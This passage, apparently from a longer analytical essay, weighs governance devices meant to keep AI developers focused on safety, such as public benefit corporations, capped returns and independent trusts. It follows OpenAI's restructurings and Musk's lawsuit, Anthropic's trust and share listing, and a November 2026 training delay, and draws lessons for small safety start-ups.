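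Another weakness is that guardians may have better motives than founders but understand the technology less well. Weiss distinguishes the technical skill a director needs to judge whether a system might escape control from the skill of foreseeing its effects on society. An outsider may foresee social effects as well as a founder but will rarely match the technical skill of someone who has spent years building the system. A suspicious guardian without that skill might block a safe product because the founders' honest reassurances sound self-interested.

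Defenders can reply that trustees choose directors and do not have to judge each model themselves. The directors can hire outside evaluators and listen to the company's safety researchers. Weiss accepts that guardians have little reason to doubt founders who warn of a danger. Guardians will therefore tend to err towards delay, which is expensive but usually easier to correct than a catastrophe. This reply is weaker if nobody on the board can tell a good technical argument from a bad one. thezvi thinks Anthropic's trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

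Investors with strategic aims can profit in ways that a cap on returns does not limit. A cloud provider may want an AI start-up to buy computing power, and a software company may want early access to the start-up's models. Such investors might push for a fast release even after reaching the cap. According to figures Weiss cites, deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial aims ahead of strategic ones.

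This is a strong objection to using a cap to change investors' behaviour, but the cap still sends money above the limit to the charity, whatever the investor hoped to gain. Companies can also limit strategic investors' formal influence, as Anthropic does by giving Google and Amazon shares without general voting rights. These investors still control computing power, so a company would also need several suppliers and long contracts that the suppliers cannot easily cancel.

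A cap on investors' returns can make them **averse to risk** and lead them to oppose safety work. Suppose two investors each own half of a start-up that they could sell today for $100 million, or $50 million each. A long safety programme would delay the sale, and the price would then be $160 million or $80 million, with equal probability. An investor with no cap would get $80 million or $40 million, an average of $60 million, and should support the programme. An investor with a cap of $50 million would get $50 million or $40 million, an average of $45 million, and would prefer to sell now.

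The same arithmetic would also lead the capped investor to oppose a reckless launch with the same possible prices, which favours safety. A cap therefore discourages financial gambles of every kind, and whether this helps depends on how many of them are dangerous. OpenAI's cap of 100 times the investment was so high that it would have affected few early decisions, but a cap low enough to change them would have made it much harder to raise money.

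Weiss thinks **ordinary corporate law** already permits much of what PBCs are meant to allow. Directors of a normal company can spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will help shareholders in the long run, and courts seldom second-guess them. Start-up investors rarely sue anyway, because a reputation for suing would put off founders. Shareholders who care about safety can also negotiate veto rights in the charter. A founder who wants only a safety budget and a veto on selling to an arms maker could get both without forming a PBC.

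PBC status is more useful when safety would cost shareholders money. If an ordinary developer cancelled a product worth $10 billion because of a small risk of catastrophe, its directors might struggle to show any long-term gain for shareholders. PBC directors could openly defend the decision as a benefit to the public. When a company is sold for cash, its directors must normally seek the best price, but PBC directors could probably accept $90 million from a careful buyer over $100 million from a reckless one. This is uncertain because Delaware courts have not yet explained how to apply the duty to balance.

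Weiss also argues that unusual structures deter investors and talented staff, which might prevent useful AI as well as harmful AI. One study that Weiss cites found only 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, when venture capital funds made about 50,000 investments. But those figures mostly reflect how few founders chose the form. Chen and Mezzanotti found that PBCs raised venture capital at twice the rate of ordinary companies, which suggests that the label alone does not deter investors. A trust that can replace the board may deter them more, and Anthropic's success in raising money is weak evidence that a start-up with less bargaining power could do the same.

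Even a guardian who resists all pressure controls only one company. Fried and Reiter warn that if a developer gives up a dangerous but profitable project, a competitor without guardians can take it over. This objection is strongest for products that several companies could build within a few months of each other. It is weaker for a developer with a long lead, and for a safety company such as Apollo, whose mission directors mainly have to stop it from abandoning research that few competitors want to do.

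## Have those devices held at OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried most of these devices with far more money at stake than a small safety company is likely to have. OpenAI began as a charity and has rebuilt its legal structure twice. Anthropic created its trust in 2023 and changed the trust's powers shortly before listing its shares.

### OpenAI's first eight years

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. Musk gave $38 million, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). In early 2018 he proposed to take control, either by owning most of a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board that year.

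OpenAI needed more money for computing than donors would give. In 2019 it created a company with capped returns, and investors accepted terms that gave them no control. The charity's board could dismiss the company's chief executive, Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

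The directors could not run OpenAI without its staff. Many employees were about to sell shares at a high price, and a long crisis would probably have ruined the sale. Fried and Reiter argue that the dismissal harmed both the investors and the mission, according to Fortune (2026). The charity certainly lost some of its most independent directors because of the dismissal.

### The plan to end the charity's control

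In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the company into a PBC in which the charity would hold shares but no longer control it. Investors wanted a simpler structure, and in 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on a restructuring.

In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, AI researchers, legal scholars and Nobel prize winners published an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. The attorneys general had leverage because they supervise charitable assets, and control of OpenAI was among the most valuable any charity had ever held. In May OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all.

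Nobody has shown how much the letter contributed. The officials' influence is easier to trace. Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI talked to them for nearly a year and made several changes as a result. The conditions of the October 2025 restructuring included the OpenAI Foundation's control of the company's board, its safety veto and the rule that puts the mission first in safety decisions. They also keep some of the Foundation's directors off the company's board.

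A governance expert told Fortune they would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax the agreement because it lowered the price of a future share listing. If the attorneys general agreed, the conditions would not have held once they cost OpenAI money.

The Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft got 27%, and employees and other investors got 47%. The Foundation will receive more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold, to above $5 trillion.

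Whether the Foundation gained financially depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had allowed investors and employees to receive $1 trillion, with everything above that going to the charity. If the company paid out $1 trillion, the charity would have received nothing under the caps, but its 26% stake would bring it $260 billion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the charity would have received $4 trillion under the caps, but its current stake would bring it $1.3 trillion, not counting any further shares it might receive. The charity would receive the same amount under either arrangement if the payout were about $1.35 trillion. It therefore gave up money in the case the cap was meant for, in which one company captures an enormous share of the gains from AI, and gained in more ordinary cases.

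### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in August 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft of "stealing a charity". After a three-week trial, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

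They found that any harm to Musk had happened before the cut-off dates for his claims, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022. OpenAI had created its for-profit company in 2019. Musk promised to appeal, but the judge suggested he might struggle, according to Fortune (2026). The appeal his company xAI was pursuing in the summer of 2026 is part of a separate trade secrets case.

The jury found that Musk's claims came too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had kept its promises. Both sides overstated this result. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk called the verdict a precedent for looting charities. A charity may change over many years, so a donor who waits to see how a conversion turns out may lose the right to sue. The time limit would hardly stop the attorneys general from enforcing the conditions OpenAI accepted, because those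 date only from October 2025.

### What the Foundation has done with its money and powers

The OpenAI Foundation promised in 2025 to spend $25 billion, with no deadline, initially on curing diseases and on technical work to make society more resilient to AI. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for the Foundation's AI safety giving in 2026 is 1% of that commitment and about 0.2% of the 2025 value of its stake in OpenAI. The Foundation has not published a list of its AI grants, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money goes to scrutiny of AI developers and how much to tools those developers would welcome. One innocent explanation for the slow start is that the Foundation's wealth is mainly in OpenAI shares, which were not yet publicly traded.

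How the safety committee uses its powers is even harder to judge from outside. A committee with a veto can change a launch by asking for another month of tests, and if OpenAI agrees, the public may never hear about it. In that case, the committee would look much the same to outsiders as one that approves everything.

The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes OpenAI as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder that has mostly formal control. The large overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's supports this description. But the Foundation can appoint every director of the company, which an ordinary charitable shareholder with 26% of the votes could not do. A Foundation board with different members could later use that power, but only if the Foundation's directors, who choose their own successors, pick people willing to use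 it.

### Whom Anthropic's trust has elected

Anthropic's trust gained its board seats later than planned. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a timetable from the press under which the trust could elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from November 2024. The trust elected its first director, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, in May 2024 and its second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in May 2025. By the spring of 2026 it had also elected Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The board had by then grown to seven, and the trust's directors briefly held a majority.

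After Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026, the trust's directors made up half the board instead of a majority. Three directors remained from the trust and three from the shareholders, though public announcements did not make clear who the trust's third director was.

These directors have experience running large organisations, but none made their name in AI safety. The trustees have similar backgrounds. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, worked in global health. Ben Bernanke led the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine is an expert on national security. The physicist Christopher Stubbs, a former dean of science at Harvard, joined them in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. They may be good at recognising when a chief executive is avoiding a question, but it is less clear whether they could recognise a flawed technical argument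 about a new model.

The trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks, but there is no publicly known case of it changing one. This is only weak evidence that the trust is powerless, because its advice is private and the directors it elects could stop a bad proposal before it reaches a vote. Still, the trust's supporters have to argue from its design because they have no public examples of its influence on these decisions.

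### What changed before Anthropic listed its shares

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, Anthropic tells investors that the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. But the trust chooses only three of the seven directors alone. The other shareholders, whom the founders can outvote, choose another three. The trust nominates the seventh, who cannot join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Observers expect the founders to control that committee.

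Suppose the trust's three directors want to postpone a launch and the founders' three do not. The seventh director decides. If that director sides with the founders, the trust cannot replace them without the committee's approval. The founders cannot install a loyal director, because only the trust can nominate one. Each side can therefore reject the other's candidate, but the trust is one vote short of the majority that Anthropic's description suggests.

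In The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote about guardians with Reiter, considers the trust's authority "watered down" but does not think the changes fundamentally alter how Anthropic is governed. The Nasdaq stock exchange normally requires independent directors on a nominating committee. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's control of the board has thus helped a founder gain a say over one of the trust's seats.

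In another respect the trust became more secure. In the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Ending it now requires a majority of the votes and the agreement of all seven co-founders, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any one founder can therefore stop investors from ending the trust. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warns that founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over whether a model was safe.

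They would have financial reasons to do so. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee $4.4 million on paper. Employees' votes on these special matters depend mainly on shares they have pledged to charity, which weakens the personal motive but does not remove it, because most also own unpledged shares.

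Anthropic's public shareholders can outvote neither the founders nor the trust, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company also warned them that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term, The Straits Times reported. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares, and the price rose by about a third on the first day. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told The Irish Times that investment managers had called him for months before the listing but asked few questions about governance. Investors may have trusted the company's leaders or assumed that its safety promises would never cost much.

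### The delay of November 2026

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. According to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), he believed that spending an extra year or two on making AI systems safe could greatly reduce the danger. On thezvi's reading of the more cautious October filing, Anthropic would let evaluators in on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its AI research.

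On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems were safe, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Eleven days later, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continued.

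The delay is good evidence of how Anthropic behaves, because the company did more on its own than its filing had promised, just after acquiring thousands of new shareholders. But the delay does little to show whether the trust works, since Amodei and the other founders had wanted to slow down for months and did not need trustees to make them. Better security also has commercial value to a company whose models are worth stealing, so even a purely profit-seeking developer might have accepted some delay.

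The practical effect was probably small. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is 5–7% of the delay's length, and less than 1% of the year or two that Amodei had hoped for. One company cannot slow a field much while its competitors keep training, so the small effect is no reason to doubt Anthropic's sincerity. But Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The six-week delay was not very costly for a company with $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

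### Failure, partial success or the work of officials?

People who look at these two histories draw three different conclusions, and each leads to a prediction that future events could contradict.

| Reading | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The structures failed | Guardians will give way whenever the mission becomes expensive | Altman's return in 2023; the end of OpenAI's profit cap; the trust's weaker hold on its fourth seat | OpenAI's charity still appoints the board |
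| The structures preserved something | These companies will keep commitments that an ordinary company would drop | The charity's control and its $130 billion stake; the rule that all seven founders must agree to end the trust | No public case of a guardian overruling the founders since 2023 |
| Outside officials did the work | Commitments will hold where a company needs official consent and weaken elsewhere | OpenAI changed its plan while it was negotiating with the attorneys general | Anthropic delayed its model although no official required it |

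The argument that these devices have failed is strongest on money. OpenAI removed its profit cap once the cap became an obstacle to new investment, and the charity that was supposed to benefit from the cap agreed. If this argument is right, OpenAI will ask for looser conditions when its existing ones lower its share price, and Anthropic's trust will fill its seats with people the founders already like. The argument is weaker on control, because investors had good reason to want to end the charity's control of OpenAI but did not succeed.

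A rough comparison with xAI, Musk's AI company, gives some support to the more hopeful view. xAI was also a PBC, but it had no charity or trust above it, and it dropped the status without a public struggle. OpenAI could not leave its charity so easily. The comparison is weak because Musk controlled xAI, but it does suggest that PBC status preserves very little without an independent body to defend it.

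OpenAI's charity had full legal control of the company in both 2023 and 2025. It gave way within days in 2023, when it faced staff and investors alone, but kept its control in 2025, when two attorneys general backed it. Official support seems the most likely reason for the different results, although the disputes also differed. Employees were defending a popular leader in 2023, whereas in 2025 they stood to receive ordinary shares whoever appointed the board.

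Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had to approve the new limits on its trust. The securities regulator checks a company's disclosures but doesn't judge whether its structure serves the public. The founders could therefore strengthen their own position in a few months, while OpenAI had to bargain for nearly a year.

The officials who intervened had the legal right to do so only because OpenAI had started as a charity, so the second and third readings are partly compatible. A founder who wants such protection cannot rely on officials to intervene, but can choose a legal form that allows them to.

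At Anthropic, the founders' voting control has probably been a more important protection so far than the trust, because it lets them ignore shareholders who dislike a delay. Founders also hold most of the votes at Meta and at Google's parent company, neither of which has a trust devoted to safety. Founder control should keep Anthropic cautious as long as Amodei and his colleagues are, but it offers little protection if they change their minds. Evidence that the trust works would have to come from a case in which the founders wanted to release a model and the trust's directors stopped them.

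### How much can a ten-person company learn?

Both developers have advantages that a small safety company lacks. Amazon and Google accepted Anthropic shares without ordinary votes because they badly wanted a stake. An investor offering $3 million to a ten-person company can easily invest elsewhere and may refuse unusual terms. Studying only these two developers also introduces survivorship bias, because founders who proposed a trust and then failed to raise money left no securities filings to study.

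A small company would also lack the public attention that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. Journalists and law professors read Anthropic's filing within days, and Nobel prize winners wrote to officials about OpenAI. Hardly anyone would notice if a small company abolished its mission director. It could partly make up for this by publishing its charter and promising to tell past donors before changing the parts that protect the mission.

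Employees can reverse the removal of a chief executive even more easily at a small company than at OpenAI, where nearly all of the 770 employees had to threaten to resign to bring Altman back in 2023. In a company of ten, losing three engineers along with the chief executive may end the business, so a mission director should find out what the staff think before challenging the chief executive. Such a director is more useful for blocking a sale of the company than for removing a founder, because employees cannot undo the block by threatening to resign.

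Anthropic took more than a year longer than planned to give its trust a majority, despite having a strong interest in its reputation. A start-up that is short of time may also delay, and may never fill a seat it has merely reserved. The charter could set a deadline for appointing the mission director and a penalty for missing it, such as a ban on selling new shares until the director is in place.

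Rules that require founders to agree before ending the mission protections also get weaker as the number of founders falls. If each founder independently had an even chance of wanting to end the protections, seven founders would all agree to do so less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for two founders. Real founders influence each other, so the true difference is smaller, but a company with two founders still needs to require the consent of someone else.

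Two attorneys general are unlikely to spend a year on a firm with ten staff, but a company that grows out of a charity could give that role to the charity, which could keep some shares and a right to veto any change to the mission. The charity's directors would then need to be independent of the founders. OpenAI has only partly achieved this, and it may be even harder for a small charity, whose board often consists of the founders' friends.
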